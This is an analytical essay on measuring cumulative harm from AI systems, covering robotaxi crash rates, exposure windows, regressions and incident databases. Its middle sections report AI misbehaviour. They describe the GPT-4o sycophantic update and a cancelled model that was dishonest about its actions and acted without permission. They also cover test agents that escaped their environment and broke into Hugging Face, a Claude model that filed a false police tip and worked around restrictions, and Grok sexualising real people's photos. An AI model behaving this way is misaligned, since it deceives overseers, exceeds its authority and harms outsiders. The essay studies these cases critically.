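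These are a company's figures about itself, but the crash reports behind them are public, and an independent study reached a similar conclusion. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, read the reports of driverless-car crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

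The estimated benefit depends on the place and the method. IIHS found 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but it measures a different outcome over a longer period and adjusts its benchmark for the parts of the city where its cars drive most.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two limits of the IIHS comparison. Waymo's driverless cars didn't use freeways during the study, and they often drive empty, so fewer people can be injured in a collision. Empty driving also affects which crash rate should be compared with the human benchmark. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. If the share were exactly half, a robotaxi would drive two miles for every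 mile it carried someone, so its 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would become 1.34 per million miles with a passenger. That is 64% below the human benchmark instead of 82%. The adjusted figure is fairer for a rider who would otherwise have driven, but not for one who would have taken an ordinary taxi, which also drives empty between fares.

Neither of RAND's scenarios has happened. No company sold driverless cars to the public in 2020. Waymo's lifetime mileage is under 0.01% of what Americans drive in one year, but its injury rate would already satisfy the 75% policy. Waymo reached that rate without widespread deployment, which weakens RAND's judgement that this was implausible. The comparison isn't exact, because Waymo's project began in 2009 and its cars operate in a few cities with little snow, whereas RAND imagined cars that would eventually do most of the country's driving.

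Much less is known about Tesla. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counts eight crashes in the first two months of its Cybercab service. That count means little without the mileage. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, but not miles driven. IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo.

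The reports also cover very different events. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes a Tesla report that the regulator's system classes as a remote operator's collision. In another, listed in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, a car drove over a pothole in Dallas at about 29 miles per hour, and a rider later said they had sought medical care.

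*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, argues that the company's robotaxi crashes are rising faster than its miles. That could mean the cars are becoming less safe, but a crash rate can also rise because the driving gets harder. With Tesla's supervised system, which requires a human to watch the road, the share of miles driven on city streets rose from 36% to 42% between the company's November 2025 and October 2026 reports.

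### Koopman's objections

Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University has worked on driverless-car safety for about 30 years. He agrees that driverless cars should do no more harm overall than human drivers, but he thinks safety requires more than a low total.

Part of his complaint is that nobody knows how safe a car is when it goes on sale. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) point out that RAND's model takes the initial safety level as known. Human drivers in the US kill about one person per 74 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car's death rate is 10% lower, a developer would need some 28 billion miles of driving, about a hundred times Waymo's total. Human drivers would kill about 384 people over that distance, and with fewer expected deaths, a 10% difference could be due to chance. A regulator therefore couldn't use deaths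 to apply the 10% policy before release.

This objection seems right, but it isn't a reason to wait for certainty, which would never come. Koopman and Wagner would let a developer launch with less confidence if it had tested as much as practicable, followed established engineering standards and committed to watching for near misses and fixing their causes before anyone died. They rule out using future updates as an excuse for low standards at launch.

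Injuries are much more common than deaths, so their rate can be measured much sooner. Over 271 million miles, human drivers would have been expected to have about four deaths at the national average rate, but over a thousand injury crashes at Waymo's benchmark rate. Koopman and Widen doubt how well injury rates predict deaths, partly because one faulty update could cause a cluster of severe crashes across a whole fleet.

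Koopman's best-known objection is that the total doesn't show who gets hurt. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines that driverless cars cut annual US road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but that every victim is a child hit on a school crossing by a speeding car that ran a red light. He expects the public to reject this result despite the lower total, and thinks it would have good reason to. A less extreme case is a robotaxi that protects its passengers but puts pedestrians at greater risk.

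Waymo's cars don't appear to have shifted risk from passengers onto pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. They had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than the human benchmark, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. The concern about shifted risk still applies to companies that publish no such breakdown, and to narrower patterns that a broad category can hide, such as failing to stop for school buses or blocking fire engines.

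Risk can also shift from future road users onto present ones, which Koopman and Widen call ethically controversial. In the simplified model, present road users suffer the 8,300 extra deaths in the early years. Koopman (2023) told San Francisco's transport authority that deployment should follow a "do no harm" strategy. RAND's 10% policy largely satisfies this because the first cars are already better than humans on average, though an individual pedestrian could still be worse off.

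Templeton would reply that delay also harms people. In his view, every risky mile on a public road also improves the system, because programmers can correct each mistake for the entire fleet. The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road-safety offices, made a related complaint in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

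This reply is strong when a company has good evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers. It is much weaker when the company is guessing, because the company may have strong reasons to guess favourably. *The Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Governance Problem* (Koopman, Safe Autonomy, 2022) illustrates this with a founder who will lose $1 billion unless a driverless demonstration goes ahead by December 31. The founder estimates a five-in-six chance that nobody gets hurt. Going ahead is clearly the best financial bet, since a settlement with any victim would cost a few million dollars.

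Koopman instead proposes that a car meet three minimum requirements. It must be no worse than human drivers overall, must not raise the risk to any identifiable group, and must obey the rules of the road unless it has a good reason not to. Once a car meets these, he agrees with RAND that there is no reason to wait for perfection. They therefore disagree less in practice than the rhetoric on either side suggests, and a company with Waymo's injury record is close to satisfying both on net harm.

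### Why cars can be counted

Researchers can estimate the total harm from driverless cars because the cars record how many miles they drive, the law requires companies to report crashes, and decades of police records show how often human drivers crash. Chatbot developers rarely publish comparable usage figures.

Even for cars, counting crashes takes a lot of work. Human drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises its human benchmark for injuries. Driverless car companies, by contrast, had to report even trivial contact until June 2025. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal records, removed duplicates to reach 977 incidents, and discarded those that happened off public roads, weren't crashes or occurred under manual control. They judged 22% of the remaining 736 serious enough for a person to have reported. They warn that reading crash reports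 by hand will become unworkable as fleets grow, and they want better national data on crashes and miles driven.

The baseline is also easier to choose for a driverless car, since most passengers would otherwise have travelled in a vehicle with a human driver. By contrast, someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice might otherwise have asked a doctor, searched the web or done nothing.

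## How harm builds up between one version and the next

Waymo's crash rates are averages over years of driving and many versions of its software. They don't show how much of the harm came from one bad version, or how much a quicker response would have prevented. Measuring either requires following a single fault from beginning to end.

### The exposure window

A fault begins when a developer introduces it, usually without knowing, for example by changing the training data. The developer then releases the faulty version. Eventually someone notices the bad behaviour, engineers diagnose the cause and fix it, and users adopt the fix. The *exposure window* runs from the day the fault first reaches users to the day the fix has reached all of them. The harm in that time is roughly

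$$H = r \times u \times D$$

where $r$ is the extra harm that the fault causes per unit of use, $u$ is use per day and $D$ is the number of days in the window. Multiplying $u$ by $D$ gives the exposure.

Suppose a chatbot handles 50 million conversations a day and has a fault that causes 2 harms per million conversations, or 100 a day. The developer takes 10 days to notice the fault, 3 to diagnose it, 2 to fix it and 5 to get the fix to everyone. Over those 20 days, the fault causes 2,000 harms. This is a slight overestimate, because some users get the fix before the last day. The table shows how different remedies would change the total.

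| Remedy | Step affected | Days in window | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 20 | 2,000 |
| A test finds the fault before launch | Release | 0 | 0 |
| Monitoring finds the fault in 5 days | Noticing | 15 | 1,500 |
| Better logs reveal the cause in 1 day | Diagnosis | 18 | 1,800 |
| The developer returns to the previous version | Diagnosis and fixing | 15 | 1,500 |
| All users get the fix at once | Adoption | 15 | 1,500 |
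| A crude patch removes 80% of the harm from day 10 | None, but the harm rate falls | 20 | 1,200 |

Returning to the previous version saves time because nobody has to understand the fault first. A crude patch doesn't make the next version arrive any sooner, but it works even better because it takes effect as soon as someone notices the problem.

A developer can also release to fewer people at first, which lowers $u$. This helps less if the developer relies on complaints to find harms. Suppose users report one harm in 50, and the developer investigates after 20 reports. About 1,000 harms then occur before it investigates, however many people use the product. In general, if users report a share $q$ of harms and the developer investigates after $k$ reports, the expected number of harms by then is $k/q$.

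Those 1,000 harms take 10 days to occur with the full audience and 100 days with a tenth of it. The smaller audience reduces harm only in the 10 days after that, from 1,000 to 100, so the total falls from 2,000 to 1,100. But if automated monitoring would find the fault on day 10 with either audience, the smaller release cuts the total from 2,000 to 200. Gradual release therefore reduces harm much more when the developer actively looks for faults.

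### A bad update that lasted five days

In April 2025, OpenAI went through the whole sequence in about five days. An update had made GPT-4o *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear the model was misbehaving. Late that night OpenAI edited the system prompt to quickly reduce the worst of the behavior, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version. The Decoder (2025) reports that free users had the old version back by Tuesday, April 29, and that paying users were due to get it later that day.

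OpenAI quickly rolled back the sycophantic update, but *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at the time at 500 million people a week. In a chatbot with 5 million weekly users, the same fault would have to last 100 times as long, about 500 days, to reach the same exposure. OpenAI gives no estimate of how many people the update harmed. If it led one weekly user in a million to do something dangerous, that would be 500 people. A test of only the final model would miss them all, because the rollback returned ChatGPT to the version of GPT-4o it ran before the update.

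OpenAI could have stopped the update before launch. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. But the automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy, looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI launched it based on that trial and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial shows a weakness in the ways of learning described earlier that expose fewer people to harm. A small trial protects the public only if the developer measures the harm it is worried about. This one exposed few people, as a trial should, but it measured approval, and people often approve of being agreed with.

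Most of OpenAI's promised changes apply before release. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, consider an optional early-access phase, and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good. It also admitted that it hadn't announced the update properly because it expected the change to be subtle. Better announcements could help users notice problems, since people who know a model has changed are more likely to connect odd behaviour with the update.

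### A restriction that came late

OpenAI took most of the time before GPT-4o's first patch to notice the problem. The problem with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was visible to anyone who looked. Grok has an account on X, xAI's social network, where it edits photos when users ask. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress real women and children in photos, and it posted the results publicly.

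Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, traced a surge in Grok's image posts to December 31, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days and posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine. The reporters used two AI models to classify 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

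The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, arrived at a higher figure. It classed about 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the centre scaled this up to about 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days. The centre's count included men, children and people in swimwear, and covered a slightly longer period. Its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children rests on 101 such images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Even the lower estimates are very large. The OECD's incident monitor covers the whole episode in *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026).

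X first restricted the feature on January 8, limiting image creation on the site to certain paying users. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), dated January 5, had already analysed over 20,000 images and found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing. Conger and colleagues' estimate works out at about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. At that average rate, acting on January 5 instead of January 8 would have prevented about 600,000 of them.

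The case also shows a weakness in the formula, which treats the harm rate and use per day as separate numbers. Here the harmful feature itself drew people in, and use rose about fourteenfold. On January 6, X's head of product celebrated the highest engagement in the site's history, though he didn't mention the images. Similarly, GPT-4o's users liked the sycophantic version in the trial. A company that watches only its usage figures may mistake a fault like this for a success.

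A fair total would subtract the images that people would have made with other tools, but that probably wouldn't change it much. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for faked sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Videos and still images aren't directly comparable, but the total is far larger than that.

It is also hard to say when the period of harm ended. On January 14, X stopped letting anyone ask Grok's account for images of real people in revealing clothes. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly refused to produce bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that its separate app and website still let users make sexual images in private. An end-state score for Grok in late January would therefore have depended on whether the tester used it on X or through the app or website. Changes to the software also could not remove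 images that people had already copied.

### Regressions

A *regression* is an update that makes a system worse in some respect than the version it replaces. The GPT-4o update was a regression that reached the public. In September 2026, OpenAI caught another before release and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

GPT-6.1 Astra had been due out in October. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model wasn't always honest about what it had done, and that it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission or used outside tools that might be unsafe. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which covered staying within its authority and reporting its actions.

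The model was better in other respects, since it was less likely to give up on a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and having it persist through difficulty. A single score that averaged these qualities might have shown an improvement, which is a good reason to compare each new version with the old one separately for each kind of harm.

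Suppose OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra in October and replaced it when the GPT-6.2 models came out on November 17. The public would have used it for between 17 and 47 days. Testing the latest model in December would have given the same result with or without that release, so OpenAI gets no credit for cancelling it under an end-state score. Cancelling it does lower the cumulative total, which would otherwise include the harm from those weeks.

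OpenAI had tests for the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra but had none for sycophancy in April 2025, which probably explains much of the difference. Developers try to build up such tests over time. For example, OpenAI checks GPT-6 Astra, the model released before the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, against jailbreaks that worked in earlier rounds of testing. This practice, called *regression testing*, catches old faults that come back but can't find new ones.

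OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra despite a regression that it disclosed. Gonzales (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that OpenAI considered the model better aligned than earlier ones but harder to monitor through its written reasoning. Weaker monitoring may lengthen the exposure window even if it doesn't raise the harm rate, because any fault will take longer to notice. A test that measures only how often a model misbehaves would miss this effect.

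### Harm before release

A model can harm outsiders before it has any users, and so before the exposure window starts, which is when a fault reaches users. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on July 16 that the intruder had gained access to some internal datasets and to credentials used by the company's services. The company found no evidence that the models it offers to the public had been tampered with.

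Hugging Face knew an AI agent was responsible but didn't know whose it was. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later. OpenAI (2026) then found that the models had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other evaluations.

One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. Another was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release and has since deactivated, so testing every public version of ChatGPT would still leave out one of the models involved. OpenAI had also turned off some safeguards to measure the most that the models could do, so the harm rate during testing may have been higher than the public would ever have faced.

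Counting users doesn't help here, because Hugging Face wasn't using the models. A better measure of exposure would be the number of test runs, or the hours agents spent running, weighted by how easily the agents could reach outside systems. Companies would have to record and publish those figures before anyone could calculate a rate.

Diagnosis took much longer than containment. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. The safety filters of leading commercial models blocked part of this work, so its team used an open-weight model on its own computers. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI published a 37-page technical account on August 26, alongside a 91-page analysis by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. That was 41 days after the first disclosure. The wait didn't add to the harm from the break-in, which was already over, but a developer that doesn't yet understand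 an incident can't be confident that its other tests are safe.

Anthropic's testing also affected outsiders. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders and filled in a form saying it might have information about one of them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, told the police on October 7 and published a report on October 9, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

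Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to tell the people affected. The police called the delay unacceptable. The harm was small because the police site had marked the tip as spam, so investigators never received it. Anthropic was lucky that someone else's spam filter caught it. If the tip had reached a detective, someone could have spent those 81 days following a false lead.

The same report covered other unintended actions, some of them on White House and other government websites. Fortune quotes Anthropic as saying that most were a kind of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. This resembles the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal. It stopped the process that had produced the false tip and cut off internet access in all its internal tests until it could show that its monitoring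 catches such behaviour.

Once Anthropic knows about a problem, it can act quickly. In another incident, in April 2026, a few outside contractors used its models for work they weren't assigned. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this access lasted several weeks and included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two of them. An outsider tipped off the company, which contained the problem within 90 minutes. Even an instant response would have shortened the two weeks of access to Mythos Preview by less than half a percent, whereas noticing the problem a week earlier would have halved it.

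The safety review that OpenAI now requires before employees use a model should prevent some harm in internal use, but it can't prevent all harm in testing, because someone has to run the model to evaluate it.

### Old versions that stay in use

The last step, adoption, can take longer than all the others. OpenAI could replace the faulty GPT-4o in about a day because it controls ChatGPT. But when other companies also offer a model, they may keep an old version for months, as Amazon did with Claude 3 Haiku. If the old model had a fault, Amazon's customers would have remained exposed to it during that time, and testing Anthropic's latest model wouldn't have revealed it.

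When a model's weights can be downloaded, a flawed version may stay in use indefinitely. Anyone who downloaded GPT-2 in 2019 can still run it today. After OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute pointed out that nobody could have done the same with an open model. The developer can publish a corrected version, but each user has to choose to install it. People who have built products on the old weights may have to redo that work, and people who like the fault have no reason to switch.

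This slow decline in use can add up. If use starts at $u_0$ per day and halves every $T$ days after the fix comes out, the total remaining use is

$$\int_0^\infty u_0\, 2^{-t/T}\, dt = \frac{u_0\, T}{\ln 2}$$

Suppose an open model has the same fault as the chatbot in the first example, 2 harms per million conversations, but only 1 million conversations a day. If use of the faulty version halves every year, people will have about 527 million more conversations with it after the fix is available. Those conversations would cause about 1,050 harms, more than half as many as the chatbot caused in its 20-day window with fifty times the daily traffic.

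The developer of an open model usually can't calculate how much harm downloaded copies cause. It may know how many times people have downloaded the weights, but it can't see how much they use their copies or what happens when they do. Any company's own count of the total harm is therefore likely to leave this part out.

Keeping old versions also has benefits. If an update is worse than the last version, people with their own copy can decline it, whereas ChatGPT's users had to wait for OpenAI to act. Hugging Face could analyse the July break-in partly because it had a model that no outside company could restrict. These benefits belong in the comparison, but they don't make it any easier to withdraw a version with a known fault. For a developer that publishes weights, testing before release therefore matters more than any later remedy.

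### How a fault can return through training data

A faulty version's output may remain after the version is retired. People post AI-written text and code online, and developers train later models on data from the web. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, argue that this is a hidden form of reinforcement learning. Users tend to share the answers they like, so the next model learns mostly from those.

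The researchers simulated the process with Qwen3 4B, a small open model. They gave it 1,000 puzzles of each of three kinds: rearranging stacks of blocks, planning the work of Mars rovers, and Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes around a grid. In place of users, a computer program threw out every wrong answer. The researchers trained the model on its own correct answers, gave the new version the same puzzles, and repeated these steps for five generations. They also reused correct answers from earlier generations, and when a puzzle had several, they kept the shortest plan.

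After five generations, the model solved about three times as many block and Sokoban puzzles as at the start, and about five times as many rover puzzles. Most of the improvement came in the first three generations. The model also learned to solve longer problems, going from block-moving plans that were mostly under 20 steps to many of up to 35 in the fifth generation. Since the researchers trained and tested on the same puzzles, the results show that a model can build on its own successes, but not how well it would do on unfamiliar problems.

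Corrêa and colleagues also prove the link to reinforcement learning. A standard algorithm called REINFORCE adjusts a model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and $R(x,y)$ is the reward. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ points towards the changes that make that answer more likely. If the reward is 1 for answers that people keep and 0 for the rest, the rejected answers drop out, and the remaining gradient points in the same direction as ordinary training on the kept answers. Whoever selects the answers is therefore in effect choosing the reward. Answers from earlier generations need an extra weight, because a different model produced them.

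The safety worry is that, with a public product, nobody has deliberately chosen the reward. It depends on what millions of people happen to share, and it could work against the developer's safety training. If the people or tools that select the answers are biased, the bias could grow from one generation to the next. The planning experiments don't measure any of this, because they used a program that always identified wrong plans, and they tracked skill at puzzles, not harm.

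Under simple assumptions, a fault grows from one version to the next if people keep faulty answers more often than sound ones. Suppose 4% of a model's answers have a certain fault, and people keep a faulty answer $a$ times as often as a sound one. If the next version exactly imitates the kept answers, the odds of a faulty answer are multiplied by $a$. The program in the experiments kept no faulty answers ($a = 0$), so none reached the training data. If people keep faulty answers half as often as sound ones, the fault falls from 4% to about 0.1% after five new versions. But if the fault is flattery and people keep flattering answers 1.5 times as often, it rises to 24%. In reality, developers also train on other data and correct faults they know about, so the faults most likely to grow are those that users like and developers haven't noticed.

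The GPT-4o update is the closest real example. It added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update is evidence that users' approval can make a model worse, but not that text on the web does the same, because OpenAI deliberately trained on the ratings and changed several other things at the same time.

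A developer can reduce the risk by keeping a faulty version's conversations, and users' ratings of them, out of later training. It can do this for its own logs if it has recorded which version wrote each reply. It has much less control over copies on the web, which rarely come with a version number.

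## Counting harm with incident databases

A developer with good logs can trace a fault from release to fix, but everyone else mostly learns about harm from news stories, lawsuits and complaints. An *incident database* is a public or official collection of such reports. Adding up the entries about a company's products in the best-known AI databases doesn't measure the company's cumulative harm, although these databases are useful for other purposes.

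### How the databases work

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, runs the AI Incident Database, which covers harms and near harms from AI systems in real use. Anyone can submit a report. Editors review the reports and group those about the same event under one numbered incident. They also accept alleged harms, so an entry doesn't establish that an AI system caused harm.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, relies on software instead. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service scans over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into *incidents*, in which AI led to harm, and *hazards*, in which it plausibly could. The models also classify the individual articles, and the monitor uses the most common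 label. Another model then rates the severity, writes a summary and compares the new entry with the ten most similar existing ones to check for duplicates.

MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes its reports from the AI Incident Database. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains that the tracker uses language models to classify 1,600 incidents by cause, type of risk and severity. For each incident, the model rates ten kinds of harm separately, on a scale based on work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

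### What the counts show

The AI Incident Database numbers its incidents in order, so its growth is easy to follow. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) gives the numbers for August to October 2025, and later instalments (Atherton, 2026) continue the series. The last row of the table uses the highest number on the database's home page in mid-November 2026.

| Period | Incident numbers | New incidents | Per month |
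|---|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 1153–1253 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 1254–1361 | 108 | 36 |
| February–April 2026 | 1362–1470 | 109 | 36 |
| May–July 2026 | 1471–1618 | 148 | 49 |
| August–mid-November 2026 | 1619–1828 | 210 | 60 |

The monthly number of reported incidents has risen by almost 80% in about a year. Booth (2026) reports in *TIME* that incidents had already risen 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had more incidents than all of 2024. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and that systems for generating images, voices or video now account for about half of all reported incidents.

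The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had about 19,660 entries on December 5, 2026, about 95 more than three days earlier and almost eleven times as many as the AI Incident Database. But the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, so the same database can be used to argue that the problem is growing or shrinking.

Even the OECD's total isn't fixed. In mid-September 2026, the monitor showed about 17,629 entries in one version and 17,048 in another.

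### Why the entries don't add up

The simplest method is to count each entry as one harm, however large or small. On the AI Incident Database's home page in November, one entry described a self-driving bus in Japan that scraped a stone wall without hurting anyone. Another described a Taiwanese romance scam that used voice-changing software and allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people of about $28 million. The range in the OECD's monitor is wider still. In early December it had one entry for a scam in Taiwan that bank staff stopped before the victim lost any money, and one for AI-enabled fraud in Brazil that costs up to 57.8 billion reais a year. OECD's *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025) covers a year's worldwide growth in deepfakes in a single entry.

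Some entries involve no harm. The OECD's software files general warnings about AI as hazards, so the monitor gained an entry in December when Elon Musk said that AI might cause human extinction. Anyone adding up harm would have to remove both hazards and duplicates. On December 4, the monitor had two entries for the same fall in the price of Bitcoin. The OECD adds articles to an entry for only four days, and says that later ones are likely to become separate events. Harms that stay in the news are therefore especially likely to be counted more than once. The monitor covered Grok's sexualised images in January, and added another entry in December when New Mexico sued xAI over such images.

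Duplicates make the total too high, but missing harms probably matter much more. According to a presentation by the MIT AI Risk Repository, most incidents of harm from AI go unreported. Driverless cars allow a rough check because companies have to report their crashes. Waymo's cars had been in about 182 injury crashes by the end of June 2026. The AI Incident Database's batch for May to July includes six Waymo incidents, whose titles describe a flooded road, a burning car, a blocked ambulance, light-rail tracks, closed construction zones and an injured cyclist. Only the last title mentions an injury. People write news stories about unusual events rather than ordinary collisions.

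Harm from chatbots is harder to check. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that about 4 million US conversations in which users raised suicide or self-harm went badly in 2025. The May–July batch has 11 entries on chatbots and self-harm, violence or other personal dangers, and these aren't limited to the US or to 2025. Most of the 4 million conversations presumably didn't end in injury, but the 11 entries don't show how many did.

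The editors' interests also affect which incidents enter the database. For that same batch, Atherton saw reports of faked videos in Kosovo's election, then searched back through the local press for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, which has fewer than 2 million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. The count for any past year can also keep rising, because incidents may be added years after the harm. One incident added in 2026 is a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021.

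The OECD is fairly open that its incident monitor measures media coverage. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and tracks which are getting more or less coverage, which is a reasonable use of the data.

### Death, fraud and distress

An analyst who removed the duplicates and found all the missing cases would still need a common unit for a death, a stolen pension and a month of distress. Money is the obvious choice, but the total then depends on the dollar value given to a life. The Taiwanese scam was about as bad as three deaths if preventing a death is worth $10 million, and about as bad as 14 if it is worth $2 million. The AI Incident Database also lacks information about costs, so the analyst would often have to guess how much money was lost.

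MIT's severity ratings avoid assigning a monetary value to harm, but they can't be added up because the levels only rank harms by severity. Two harms at level 2 are not necessarily equal to one at level 4.

Experts don't agree on the levels. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents for all ten kinds of harm. Their agreement was 0.31, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The measure penalises disagreements by the square of their size, so a score of 0.31 means the penalty was 69% of what random ratings would have produced. After the reviewers discussed their differences and agreed on final ratings, several language models matched those ratings at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other. Models could therefore help sort thousands of reports at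 low cost, but this result doesn't show that the ratings measure harm accurately, because the standard was low and covered only ten incidents.

### Blame, and which version deserves it

A company's total should include only harm that its AI caused. Most titles in the AI Incident Database contain a word such as "allegedly" or "reportedly", and the doubt is often justified. Several describe people who consulted ChatGPT before an attack. Whether the chatbot made any difference depends on what they would have done without it, which can rarely be determined from a news story. The total would be too high if an analyst counted all these cases in full, and too low if they left them all out. The analyst could instead give each case a probability and add those up, but the result would depend mostly on their opinions.

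Comparing versions is even harder, because the titles usually name a product, such as ChatGPT or Grok, or no product at all. Incident 1569 does name GPT-4o, in connection with a man's delusions and attempted suicide. But OpenAI updated GPT-4o without changing its name, and the incident is dated March 28, 2025, about four weeks before the sycophantic update. In Incident 1828, AI agents run by a safety-testing firm tried to exploit the website of the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch didn't name the models or their developers because it hadn't verified which ones were involved. That was responsible, but it means the incident can't be counted against any developer.

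These problems matter less to someone who wants to know how harm happens, because that requires a good variety of cases but not all of them. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (CSET, 2025), by Mia Hoffmann, uses the AI Incident Database to identify six routes to harm. Three are intentional: harmful design, misuse and attacks on AI systems. The others are AI failures, failures of human oversight and problems with how an organisation fits a system into its work.

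### Twice the incidents at half the harm rate

The rise in recorded incidents is hard to interpret because it depends on three things at once:

$$\text{recorded incidents} = r \times E \times q$$

Here $r$ is the harm rate, $E$ is exposure and $q$ is the share of harms recorded in the database. The databases provide only the left side of the equation.

Suppose an AI service causes 2 harms per million conversations in its first year, and an incident database records 1% of those harms. In the second year, the harm rate halves but the number of recorded incidents doubles. This could happen, for example, if the number of conversations quadrupled, if the share of harms recorded quadrupled, or if both doubled.

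| | Harms per million | Conversations (millions) | Total harms | Share recorded | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1% | 20 |
| Second year, use grew | 1 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1% | 40 |
| Second year, reporting grew | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4% | 40 |
| Second year, both grew | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2% | 40 |

When the number of incidents in a database doubles, total harm may have doubled, halved or stayed the same. The database would look identical in all three cases, and a newspaper could truthfully report in each that AI incidents had doubled.

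The OECD tries to correct for growth in AI use by dividing incidents by all AI news. This would work if news coverage grew at the same rate as use, but there is no particular reason to expect that. A month of stories about stock prices and new models would lower the ratio even if AI caused just as much harm as before.

### Harms too small to report one at a time

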